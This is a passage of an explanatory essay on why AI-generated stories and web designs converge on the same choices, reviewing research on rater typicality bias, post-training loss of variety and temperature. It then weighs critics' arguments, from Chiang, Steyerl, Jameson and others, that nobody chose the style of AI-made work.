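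*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI stories of about 5,000 words. Gemini inferred a prompt from each of 10,272 human stories in published anthologies, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote stories from those prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time. The AI stories explained their themes more and kept to a single, tidy plot. The human stories had more flashbacks, and their heroes' choices were harder to judge morally. The models also differed from one another. For example, events escalated little in Claude's stories, and GPT often used gossip to move the plot along.

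Russell and colleagues found that the human stories made rarer combinations of choices, with an average rarity of 0.71 against 0.49 for the AI stories. Part of this difference may arise because models wrote five of every six stories in the collection, so choices common among human authors could still count as rare. The anthology writers also never saw the prompts, whereas the models worked from a summary of someone else's finished story, which may well leave out what was most unusual about it.

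For that reason, *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) reanalyses only the AI stories. Two models' stories for the same prompt were 41% closer than their stories for different prompts on similar subjects. Sedaghat Payam interprets this as convergence, but it could equally mean that models follow their prompts closely. If the models wrote about Elias and his lighthouse whatever the prompt, they would score 0%, because their stories for the same prompt would be no closer than their stories for different ones. Removing the features most closely related to each prompt hardly changed the result, but this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt.

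### When convention is the point

Many people who ask for AI fiction want something familiar. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classifies about half of users' fiction prompts as fan fiction, which reuses characters from existing works. Readers of human fan fiction often search by tags such as "Enemies to Lovers", and a model lets them specify a story even more exactly. Some of the repetition in AI fiction therefore comes from users' requests, but this doesn't explain elements they didn't request, such as the lighthouse keeper.

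Xu and colleagues found that prompts which produced predictable plots from GPT-4 also tended to produce more predictable plots from human writers, with a correlation of 0.48. This is another reason to compare human and AI stories written to the same prompt.

The measured gap between AI and human fiction also depends on which human writers are used for comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue stories from the *New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish. After post-training, the model's continuations moved between topics in more even steps and contained less conflict, surprise and curiosity. The gap was largest for the *New Yorker*, where 41% of sentences in the human originals expressed one of these emotions, compared with 26.5% for the workshops and 23.2% for the website. A study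 that uses only the *New Yorker* as its baseline will therefore overstate how far AI fiction is from ordinary human writing.

Even so, by the end of post-training, the model continued literary and amateur stories in much the same style. The differences in style between its continuations of the three sources were more than 90% smaller than the differences between the human originals.

Comparisons within a genre are also difficult because stories on the same subject can follow different conventions. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) gives higher scores to stories whose events are harder to forecast. *New Yorker* stories about love averaged 0.746, and AI stories written to romance prompts averaged 0.564. The AI stories may have been more predictable because they were romances, whose readers generally expect a happy ending, whereas a love story in the *New Yorker* can end badly. In horror, the averages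 were almost the same, at 0.680 for the magazine and 0.665 for AI, though only five of the magazine's stories counted as horror.

*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a three-part plot in novels continued by Chinese models: the hero sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs. A similar doubt applies here, because many adventure novels by people also fit that description.

*Experimental Narratives* (2023) comes closer to a fair test of genre because it compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories with crowdsourced human stories on the same science-fiction theme, love between humans and humanoids. The GPT stories tend to begin "Once upon a time" in an invented city, where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. Most of them present the romance as a sign of social progress. The human writers also included technology from their own lives, such as virtual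 assistants and online dating. On this theme, the models stayed closer to stock science fiction than the people did. GPT-3.5's stories were the most alike, and a few of GPT-4's developed the theme further, so the result may not hold for 2026 models.

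## Why do models return to the same choices?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably contributes. Many of a model's most likely choices seem to come from pretraining, and post-training usually narrows the range it picks from. Nearly all the experiments used text, so applying their results to palettes and page layouts takes some guesswork.

### What an open brief leaves to the model

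The simplest explanation for sameness is that a model fills the gaps in a brief with whatever was most common in its training data.

This explains which choice comes up most often, but not why it comes up nearly every time. Suppose that 40% of the bakery pages in the training data are cream, 30% white, 20% green and 10% navy. If a model reproduced these shares, two of its pages would have the same colour 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), exactly as often as two pages from the data.

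Human designers also work from open briefs, and in Design Creativity Bench their designs varied far more than the models' did. The comparison favoured the designers in some ways, but it still suggests that open briefs don't inevitably make designs alike.

Frequency in the training data may not predict a model's most common choice well. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied the metaphors that models write in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* Their preliminary analysis suggested that word frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict where the models would converge. If the same holds for colours, the number of indigo buttons in the training data would not fully explain the purple look.

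### How a taste for the familiar narrows the choice

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to typicality bias in the people who rate models' answers. They argue that raters tend to prefer familiar-looking answers, other things being equal. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to trust text that is easy to read.

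To see what this bias would do, let *p* be the probability that the model gave an answer before anyone tuned it on ratings. Zhang and colleagues use this probability as a measure of familiarity. They assume that the reward for an answer is

reward = quality + α × ln *p*,

where α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0, raters care only about quality.

Developers commonly tune a model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise is a standard result:

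new probability ∝ *p* × *e*<sup>reward/β</sup>.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity term into *p*<sup>α/β</sup>, which combines with the *p* already there:

new probability ∝ *p*<sup>1 + α/β</sup> × *e*<sup>quality/β</sup>.

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out. The new probabilities are then the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters have any bias towards the familiar.

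If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, for example, the power is 3. Four equally good palettes would change like this:

| Palette | Before tuning | Cubed | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
| White | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| Green | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| Navy | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

Navy falls from 10% of pages to 1%, although no rater thinks it is worse than cream. The chance that two pages share a colour rises from 30% to 49%.

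Zhang and colleagues looked for a bias toward typical answers in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair rated equally correct, and checked whether raters found an answer more helpful when a model without post-training gave it a higher probability. They estimated α, the strength of the bias, at 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another. If one answer were more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in typicality, raters would find it more helpful about 59% of the time.

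These values of α can't be used directly in the formula. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 500 times the average for a 500-token answer. The power also depends on β, which differs between training runs. The measurement therefore supports a power above 1 but doesn't show how far above, and the 3 in the example is only an illustration.

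Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, and raters may prefer it for that reason. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, but they didn't control for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four. All of this evidence concerns text. A similar bias in judgements of web pages is plausible, because people in the earlier research liked typical designs more at first sight.

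### Narrowing without a bias towards the familiar

A model's choices may narrow even if raters are unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward. If cream earns a slightly higher reward than navy, a model trained only to maximise the average should always choose cream. The penalty for moving away from the original probabilities weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it.

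The formula above shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose raters don't prefer familiar palettes but rate cream 0.2 higher than each of the other three. With β at 0.1, cream's odds rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and its share goes from 40% to 83%.

The two explanations predict different outcomes for unusual work. If navy pages were unusual but raters liked them slightly better than the rest, this pressure alone would make them more common, whereas a bias towards the familiar would make them less common. Both could operate in the same model.

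### Were the favourites there from the start?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the models' repeated choices come from pretraining and that post-training mostly brings them out. They first studied four open models at several stages of post-training, using the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After the earliest stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the average similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. Later training on preferences and rewards raised it only modestly.

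A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas typically score about as high. Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more convincing, because the researchers counted the ideas directly.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model without post-training, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the five topics the researchers planned to test. The tuned model still clearly favoured one metaphor for each of four topics: time, nostalgia, doubt and language. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain these metaphors, so they can't have supplied them.

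The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the examples and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12%. An example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the answers about time still mentioned a river.

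Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich when they repeated the example five to seven times. A company's fine-tuning data could easily contain hundreds of cream pages, so fine-tuning could still introduce a house style.

The researchers also tested models that had no post-training. When the prompt just introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's completions compared time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, two other models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. The effect was weaker for other topics. For hope, the most common comparison made up only about a third of each model's answers.

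Fortier and colleagues suggest that this convergence may come from pretraining models to predict the next token. Rusia and colleagues cite the paper for that idea, but the experiments didn't test it, and the penalty used in pretraining gives a reason to doubt it. That penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With the four palettes, a model that matched the shares in the data would have an average penalty of 1.28, while a model that used the sharpened shares of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% would have a higher one of 1.54. A model that minimised the penalty would therefore keep the variety of its data.

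Perhaps the model has learned that different kinds of text use different metaphors. A cheerful assistant's reply would typically call time a river, while a poem might call it a worm. Post-training teaches the model to write as an assistant nearly all the time, so users mostly see the assistant's narrower range. The researchers could shift the answers towards mist, seeds and fog by putting metaphors about nature in the prompt, which is consistent with this account.

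An experiment could distinguish this explanation from typicality bias. Researchers would tune two copies of one model on human preference data, balancing one copy's data so that the less familiar answer wins as often as the more familiar one. If raters' bias causes the narrowing, the balanced copy should keep more variety. If the narrow range comes from pretraining, both copies should be about equally narrow, and close to what the original model produces after "Sure! Happy to help".

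Existing results suggest that sharpening is only part of the explanation. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, yet the original Llama model's most common metaphor was sometimes no longer the most common after fine-tuning. The metaphors may not have been equally good, though, and the prompts differed.

### Before and after post-training

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the training reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. In design, the first loss would make repeated runs of one brief look more alike, and the second would make designs for a bakery, a clinic and a bank look more alike.

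Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through three versions of a newer open model, Olmo 3, on 15 kinds of task. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a share of the original model's variety:

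| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The loss of variety doesn't always come from the same training stage. Training on preference pairs reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had already lost most of its variety.

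The choice of training examples also seems to matter. Think's examples all came from two other AI models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the wider range of sources caused the recovery.

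Zhang and colleagues' own data also suggest that raters' bias explains at most part of the loss of variety. Variety in poems by a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu family fell from 45.4% in the original model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. Raters' bias in the preference data could explain the last drop, but about 70% of the total loss had already happened by then.

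Some of the variety that post-training removes is not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct solutions to a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss in variety remained. The rest was variety among wrong answers. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model was giving fewer kinds of good answer on that test.

Stories show the trade-off most clearly. Sixteen stories by the original model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. However, an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Think's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the original model's even though their content was more alike, so a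 reader who noticed only the wording could miss the repetition.

### Why temperature helps so little

If tuning has raised a model's probabilities for a single choice to the power of 3, turning 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% into 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, a temperature of 3 would restore the original values. But the software applies the temperature to every token, including those with only one right answer. If the model gives a necessary closing bracket a probability of 99.9% and one wrong token the remaining 0.1%, a temperature of 3 would lower the bracket's probability to 91%. A web page can have hundreds of brackets, so it would almost certainly break before its colours became as varied as they were before tuning.

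Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested how temperature affects stories in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and 36 people rated 31 of the stories. Raising the temperature from lowest to highest increased novelty by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and made the stories about 0.5 points harder to follow. Stories from high temperatures covered much the same range of meanings as those from lower ones. The experiment used one prompt and a model that is now old.

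Later findings are consistent with this result. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that adjusting temperature can't recover variety lost in training. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that changing the prompt gave a better balance of variety and quality than asking for one poem at a time.

Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, aim to vary a page's look without disturbing its code. They have a model propose three complete themes and apply a separate temperature only to the choice among them. The model then writes the code at its usual temperature.

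### When raters have different tastes

Raters can also push a model towards safe work even when it is nobody's first choice. Suppose four bold pages are each the favourite of a different quarter of the raters, and every rater's second choice is the same plain page. The plain page beats each bold page in 75% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on these votes will score it highest. If all five pages start with a probability of 20% and β is 0.5, tuning raises the plain page to 69%.

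The Human Creativity Benchmark provides some evidence that tastes differ in this way. Hopkins and colleagues had 28 creative professionals judge AI-made landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and videos. The professionals agreed more about whether a design followed its prompt than about its visual appeal. *UI-Bench* (2025) also cites earlier research in which raters agreed only moderately about how interfaces looked.

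The professionals' agreement on landing pages fell after the first concepts. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), it was 0.48 for first concepts, 0.29 for mock-ups and 0.33 for final refinements. By the last stage all four models' pages worked, and the professionals increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. Their agreement on advertising images rose from 0.35 to 0.55 as they turned to things they could check, such as whether the type was legible.

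Low agreement can reflect weak preferences rather than strong, conflicting tastes. In the last stage, the landing pages' average ratings all fell between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, so some choices may have been close to random. Only about five people judged each kind of work. By then, ratings of usability and appeal were also strongly correlated (0.82), so the professionals didn't treat the two as separate.

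Hopkins and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgements, so the claim that averaging them would produce inoffensive work is an inference. It has some support from HPSv3, the picture-rating model that learned only from shared tastes and did badly on unconventional requests.

### Templates and tools around the model

A chat product wraps the user's words in a template before sending them to the model. Hidden markers in the template show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues tested such templates on tasks like completing stories and found that the templates made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. This fits the "Sure! Happy to help" experiment, since both the template and the cheerful opening signal that an assistant is about to reply.

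The evidence is less direct for component libraries and for system prompts, the standing instructions that a product adds to every request. Claude Code often chooses Tailwind, which could make layouts more alike, as Bootstrap may have done before AI. Bolt's pages differed somewhat from Claude's even with the same model, so the product around a model makes some difference. But the cause could be the system prompt, the templates or something else.

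Software around a model can make its work more varied. When Zhang, Bui and colleagues added their step for choosing a theme, pages generated repeatedly from the same brief became less alike, although the model hadn't changed. This doesn't show that existing products make pages more alike. Testing that would require giving the same model the same briefs with and without a product's system prompt and library.

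### Learning from AI output

Olmo 3 Think, which learned from two other models' answers, lost much of its variety. This is the most direct evidence that training on AI output can narrow a model. Fortier and colleagues also summarise research in which each new model learns from the output of the one before. Over several rounds, these models lose the rarest kinds of output and grow more alike.

Rare choices can disappear when one model learns from another's output. Suppose a new model learns its palettes from 100 pages made by the tuned model, which makes 1% of its pages navy. There is a 37% chance that none of them is navy. The new model would then have no navy pages to learn from, and neither would any later model that learned only from its pages. Real training sets contain far more pages, many of them made by people, so any such loss should be much slower.

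Repeated tuning could speed up this narrowing. If the new model learned the shares of 64% cream, 27% white, 8% green and 1% navy exactly, and developers then tuned it in the same way, cream would rise to 93%. White would fall to 7%, green to 0.2% and navy to almost nothing.

This may have already happened to web design, but that is conjecture. AI-made pages have probably entered the training data of newer models, but these experiments don't measure how those pages affect the models' choice of colours or layouts. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models on web pages from before and after ChatGPT's release and comparing their designs.

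Among the fictional characters' names that Hamilton and Mimno counted, Elias is so rare in human stories that its frequency there is unlikely to explain why models favour it. Elara came mainly from an OLMo Thinking model. If that model learned from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 Think did, it may have picked up the name from them. Counting how often those other models name their characters Elara would be an easy way to check.

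## What do critics mean when they say nobody chose the style?

Critics who say that nobody chose the style of an AI-made page may be making any of three complaints: that the look is common, that it imitates a genre for no good reason, or that no one decided on it or risked anything by it. The complaints often come together, but each can be true when the other two are false:

| | Common | Imitates a genre without a reason | No one decided |
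|---|---|---|---|
| Sunken text boxes on web pages around 2011 | Yes | No | No |
| One bakery's page, which a designer spent a month styling like a Victorian tea merchant's | No | Yes | No |
| A page whose owner rolled dice for the colours and layout and published it without looking | No | No | Yes |

*AI Makes Bad Design Look Good Enough* (Donska, 2026) gives the example of text boxes that designers drew with inner shadows. The shadows made each box look like a hole in the page, which showed people new to screens where to type. Donska used such effects herself and now finds them embarrassing, but she thinks they expressed an aesthetic position and that AI-made interfaces have none. In 2026 she reviewed work from more than a dozen software products and couldn't tell which product she was looking at without the brief. She compares such designs to a hotel room where everything is in its place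 but nothing shows which city it is in.

Donska writes that nobody decided to make this period of design embarrassing, and that people just decided to ship their work. But shipping is also a decision, since each team looked at a design and approved it. Her complaint is that teams didn't decide what would suit their particular product, which is a narrower claim than "nobody chose".

Sensible decisions can also make designs look alike. Creative Bloq's *Everything looks the same. Now what?* points out that Google, Apple and Microsoft built their design systems to make software orderly and accessible, and that a shared, safe look was a side effect.

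### Is the result just an average?

Critics who complain that AI-generated work looks common often say the reason is that AI models average what people have already made. The artist Hito Steyerl developed this idea in her 2023 essay *Mean Images*, where she calls the pictures made by image generators "statistical renderings". A photograph records light from an object, whereas a generated picture reflects what such a picture would probably look like. Steyerl found photographs of herself in the training data for Stable Diffusion and asked the model for her portrait. She describes the unflattering result as society's view of her "through a filter of average internet garbage". The "mean" in her title refers to the statistical average as well as to nastiness, stinginess and shabby origins.

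If a model literally averaged a page in the Opus 4.8 cream, (244, 241, 234), with one in navy, (0, 0, 128), the result would be a muted lavender-blue that appears on neither page. A model that has learned from both kinds of page produces one of them, usually the more common. Steyerl herself notices that generated pictures aren't average in every respect, because the bodies in them tend to be thinner than almost anyone is. A taste for certain pictures explains that thinness better than averaging does.

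Whose taste shaped the style matters to the claim that nobody chose it. The media scholar Roland Meyer describes one source of that taste in *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*, published in the journal Transbordeur. He explains that developers filtered training pictures for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney with a neural network that predicts how highly people will rate a picture. The network learned mainly from a small group of raters, most of them men from the United States and Europe. Companies also watch which pictures their customers enlarge and share. Sometimes a company changes the look outright. In March 2023, Midjourney replaced its exaggerated illustration style with something close to stock photography.

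The term "platform realism", which Meyer borrows from a lecture by Jacob Birken, describes pictures that match a verbal description, look coherent and resemble pictures people already know. Many people shaped that look through thousands of small ratings and a few company decisions. *On Machines, Users, and the Politics of Visual Style in AI-generated Images* (2026) adds that users also influence it, because they can change the defaults to varying degrees. But the raters and the company chose a general look, not one for the bakery or the clinic, so it may still be true that nobody chose it for the particular subject.

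Being common isn't necessarily a fault. In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024), a science-fiction writer and one of the best-known critics of AI art, observes that a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable even though countless people have said it before. A child's fan letter to an athlete may be just like other children's, and the athlete values it because it is heartfelt. By the same reasoning, a plain blue page could serve a clinic well even if every clinic had one, provided someone at the clinic wanted it for its patients.

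### Imitation without a reason

In his 1984 essay *Postmodernism, or the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism*, the literary critic Fredric Jameson describes pastiche as typical of his time and distinguishes it from parody. A parodist imitates a peculiar style, such as William Faulkner's very long sentences, to make fun of it, and the joke works because readers also know how people normally write. Jameson thinks this shared norm has disappeared, as professions and social groups have each developed their own ways of speaking. Without it, imitation loses its satirical point, and writers, architects and film-makers borrow old styles without commenting on them, which he calls "blank parody".

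One of Jameson's examples is the film *Body Heat*. It is set in Florida in its own day, but its art deco credits encourage the audience to watch it as though it were set decades earlier. Jameson says that such films convey "pastness", a general feeling of an earlier time, in place of actual history. A cream page with a serif headline may similarly suggest print without resembling any particular book.

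In defining pastiche, Jameson asks whether an imitation has a satirical purpose, while critics of AI design who speak of genre pastiche usually ask whether the subject gives a reason for it. An undertaker's page in sober Victorian lettering would fit Jameson's description because it mocks nothing. But if the firm has been in business since 1870, its history gives a reason for the lettering. Jameson was also writing about films and buildings that people had made, long before image generators, so pastiche can't prove that no person made the decisions.

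Meyer applies the idea to generated pictures. The photographer Boris Eldagsen, for instance, has used AI to make false memories in "the visual language of the 1940s". Meyer points out that a model's version of the 1940s may come from documentary photographs, but also from Hollywood films of the 1980s and video games that recreate the period. He sees a similar nostalgia in the sepia pictures that the film director Bennett Miller made with OpenAI's DALL-E, which look as if they date from around 1900.

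Miller is very unlikely to have left the style to chance. According to Chiang, he wrote detailed prompts, had DALL-E 2 revise the pictures repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 to get the twenty he exhibited. A person can therefore make many choices and still produce work that a critic considers generic. Miller's defenders could reply that he had a reason for the style. He had spent five years working on a documentary about AI, and old photographs of events that never happened are an apt subject for someone thinking about machines that fabricate pictures.

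In some jobs, imitation is the main purpose. In *Ultra process* (Walters, 2025), the production designer Joseph Bisat Marshall explains that film designers copy what audiences have seen before because they are "often trying to create what an audience thinks is right". A film about a 1940s newspaper needs the office that viewers expect, but a dry cleaner's website does not need to look like a financial start-up's.

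*The Two X's Problem* (CodeYam and Dani, 2026) gives a working designer's version of the complaint. As a student, the designer made an album cover for the band The XX and set the title in a font that imitated brush lettering. The typography teacher felt fooled because the two X's were identical, and the appeal of brush lettering is that every stroke differs a little.

The student had chosen the font; the trouble was that the letters looked painted when nobody had painted them. A font with several versions of each letter would have avoided the identical X's that gave it away, but the teacher would have had just as much reason to feel fooled. Signs like these, or a model's awkward drop-down arrows, help people catch only careless imitation.

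The same designer now builds design systems with Claude and finds it very good at generic work, which is often all the first version of a product needs. When asked for something more editorial, or more "brutalist" (a deliberately raw style), Claude misaligned elements and put lines in strange places. The designer argues that a distinctive brand needs "a thousand quiet decisions" about things like spacing and type, and that going from an idea to a finished identity in one prompt skips the process in which people make them.

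### How many choices does a prompt make?

Chiang makes a similar argument by counting choices. A writer chooses nearly every word, so a 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. By the same count, a 20-word brief for a web page contains about 20 choices and leaves hundreds to the program.

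Chiang argues that art requires choices at every scale, and that the small ones matter as much as the premise. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence in a good thriller with another of the same meaning and keep the book as entertaining. He therefore rejects the defence that the user supplied the idea and the model merely carried it out.

But people leave a great deal undecided in other media too. A street photographer doesn't choose the passers-by or the colour of their coats. Chiang answers that photography seemed to lack choices when it was new, but people gradually discovered how much a photographer could control. Now anyone can see the difference between a professional's pictures and an amateur's. He doesn't think a prompt of a few hundred words offers comparable room for choice.

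If that reply is right, skilled users should get recognisably better or more personal results from a generator than beginners do. The evidence in Walters's interviews is anecdotal and mixed. The photographer Rankin has become good enough at prompting Midjourney to replicate his own photographs, though he then spends heavily on retouching. The designer Dines, of Studio Blup, could not get Midjourney to draw a letter E with a star in it for an Elton John project, however he explained it. The client chose a simple idea that the studio made by hand.

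Templates are a harder case for Chiang. A baker who picks one from a gallery makes one large choice and leaves hundreds of small ones to a stranger. Few people would say that nobody chose the page's style, because the template's designer did, even without having heard of the bakery. If that counts as choosing the style, the people who shaped Claude's defaults might count as having chosen one too. But the template's designer looked at the whole page and judged that its parts belonged together, while a newly generated page may reach the public before anyone has looked at it properly.

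The difference shrinks if the baker looks at several generated pages and keeps one. Choosing among eight completely different pages settles as much as answering three yes-or-no questions, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Fifty rounds of this, with eight new ones each time, would settle as much as 150 questions. But GPT-5.5's ten pages from one brief were only about as varied as 2.4 completely different ones, so choosing among them settles little more than one question. The sameness of a model's answers therefore adds to the lack of choice, because a person decides less by picking among similar options.

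Revising a prompt can do more than picking from a set of outputs, because the user can ask for something that none of them contains. But the US Copyright Office holds that however often someone revises and resubmits a prompt, the output "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in Virginia, 2026, *Your article about AI doesn’t need AI art*). Photographers also do much of their work by accepting some pictures and rejecting others, though, and the Office was deciding who counts as an author in law, not whether anyone chose the style.

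Chiang concedes that someone who used tens of thousands of words, over many sessions, to control every detail of a picture would deserve to be called an artist. But he argues that AI companies have little reason to build a tool that allows such control, because they sell images that take little effort. He is more doubtful about writing. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he says he can't picture a technology that would give writers greater control over sentences. He compares generative AI's potential in creative writing to that of scanography, a niche art that uses the effects of digital scanners.

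Counting choices also doesn't explain why the model's own choices should be excluded. A model picks more than 10,000 tokens to write a 10,000-word story. To exclude these, Chiang needs the separate claim he makes later in the essay, that a model has no intention to communicate and so isn't really using language. *AI can’t make art, only you can*, a reply to the essay, treats this claim as the real insight and the counting as a distraction, because what matters is that a person gives the choices meaning, however many there are.

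That is a stronger argument than the one from numbers, but it applies more clearly to novels than to settings pages. A user who wants to change a password isn't looking for a message from the designer. For most interfaces, the practical question is whether anyone checked that the design suits its users.

### A portrait of Sam Altman

In 2026 The New Yorker illustrated a profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a picture by the artist David Szauder. Altman stands in a blue sweater with a blank expression. Other versions of his face, some angry and some open-mouthed, hover around his head, and he holds another in his hands. According to the credit, Szauder generated the picture with AI.

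Szauder has worked with collage, video and generative art for over a decade, since before commercial AI tools existed. He told Virginia, an art director at The Verge, that he knew from the start how he wanted to position the figure and its heads. He then shaped the faces with Photoshop and AI-based editing, corrected flaws by hand, tried different clothes and repeatedly adjusted the lighting. Aviva Michaelov, The New Yorker's digital design director, said Szauder had sent the magazine's senior art director about 15 sketches.

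This took much more than a 20-word prompt. In *Editorial illustration*, the illustrator and cartoonist Josh Kramer blames the failure of many AI illustrations on the lack of a partnership between illustrator and art director, who normally develop an idea together. Szauder did have an art director to respond to his sketches. He didn't say which AI tools he used, and most of the account is his own, but on the available evidence, the complaint that "nobody decided" applies less to this picture than the other complaints do.

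Virginia acknowledges the work that went into the picture but still considers it a wasted opportunity. The likeness varies from face to face, the backdrop resembles that of a school photograph, and the picture as a whole has a "sickly but slightly boring vibe". The Verge's art team immediately recognised it as AI-made, despite its painterly look and lack of the usual sheen. Virginia preferred an earlier AI picture Szauder made for the same magazine, so the objection isn't simply to his use of AI.

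The picture has a reason to look AI-made, since the article is about the head of an AI company, and this brings it closer to parody than to pastiche. Virginia thinks it fails as commentary because a viewer who doesn't know the signs of AI imagery could miss the point. Jameson's account explains this, because parody depends on a norm that its audience shares, and many readers may have no firm idea what separates an AI picture from any other.

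Virginia also argues that AI lacks the self-awareness to parody itself, even with a person in control. This is less convincing, since people draw parodies with pencils, which have no self-awareness either. Parody may not even need a fully conscious parodist. In *Capitalism, Modernism and Postmodernism*, Eagleton replied to Jameson that a sort of parody survives in postmodern culture, although the culture isn't particularly conscious of it.

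Despite knowing how Szauder worked, Virginia complains of "murky intentionality". Viewers usually know much less. They see only the finished picture, and if the generator's default look survives the editing, many will guess that the artist made no decisions. Virginia's complaint is one art director's reaction to one picture, but it suggests that a familiar look can hide the choices of people who put real work into AI images.

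### Can a model take a stylistic risk?

Unusual output isn't enough to show that a model has taken a risk. A page might be black because a designer thought customers would remember it, or because of a mistake in the code, and the two pages could look identical. Improbable output isn't enough either, because the owner who rolled dice could get an improbable design without making a daring choice.

Some accounts of creative risk would include random choices. Creative Matters, a site about the creative arts in higher education, describes creative risk as going beyond conventions and beyond what others can predict, which a model at a high temperature does easily. The craft writer David Pye offered a different idea in 1968, the "workmanship of risk". Huang, who applies it to AI and design education, explains it as work in which the quality of the result is at stake throughout the making. A language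 model fits that description well, since one wrong token can spoil a page. But Huang values the risk because it keeps the maker alert and engaged, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model.

A stricter definition would say that a maker takes a stylistic risk by choosing not to use an available safe version, for a reason related to the subject, when failure of the unusual version would mean losing something. Sceptics and their opponents disagree mostly about the reason and the loss.

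A sceptic can point out that a designer who gives a bank a black page with a single line of text may lose the client and some reputation, while a model loses neither, and the user can run the prompt again for a few cents. The sceptic can also argue, without taking any view on consciousness, that a model has no position to defend. The designers who used sunken text boxes were committed to a view about what users needed, and that view could turn out to be wrong. If a model would give the same bank a white page on the next run, with an equally confident explanation, it has no such view. The explanation is poor evidence of a reason, because design tools don't always carry out the reasons they state.

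The permissive answer can draw on a debate about creativity. Many philosophers define creativity by novelty and value. Berys Gaut adds a third condition, which he calls flair (computationalphilosopher, *AI Creativity*). Helliwell argues in *Can AI create with flair* that AI systems can meet this condition if flair requires skill but not understanding. Someone could make a similar argument about risk. People judge whether a design is bold by looking at it, not by asking how nervous the designer was. An employee of a large agency may also lose little when a client's page fails. And failure can affect a model, because post-training will make its black pages rarer if raters dislike them.

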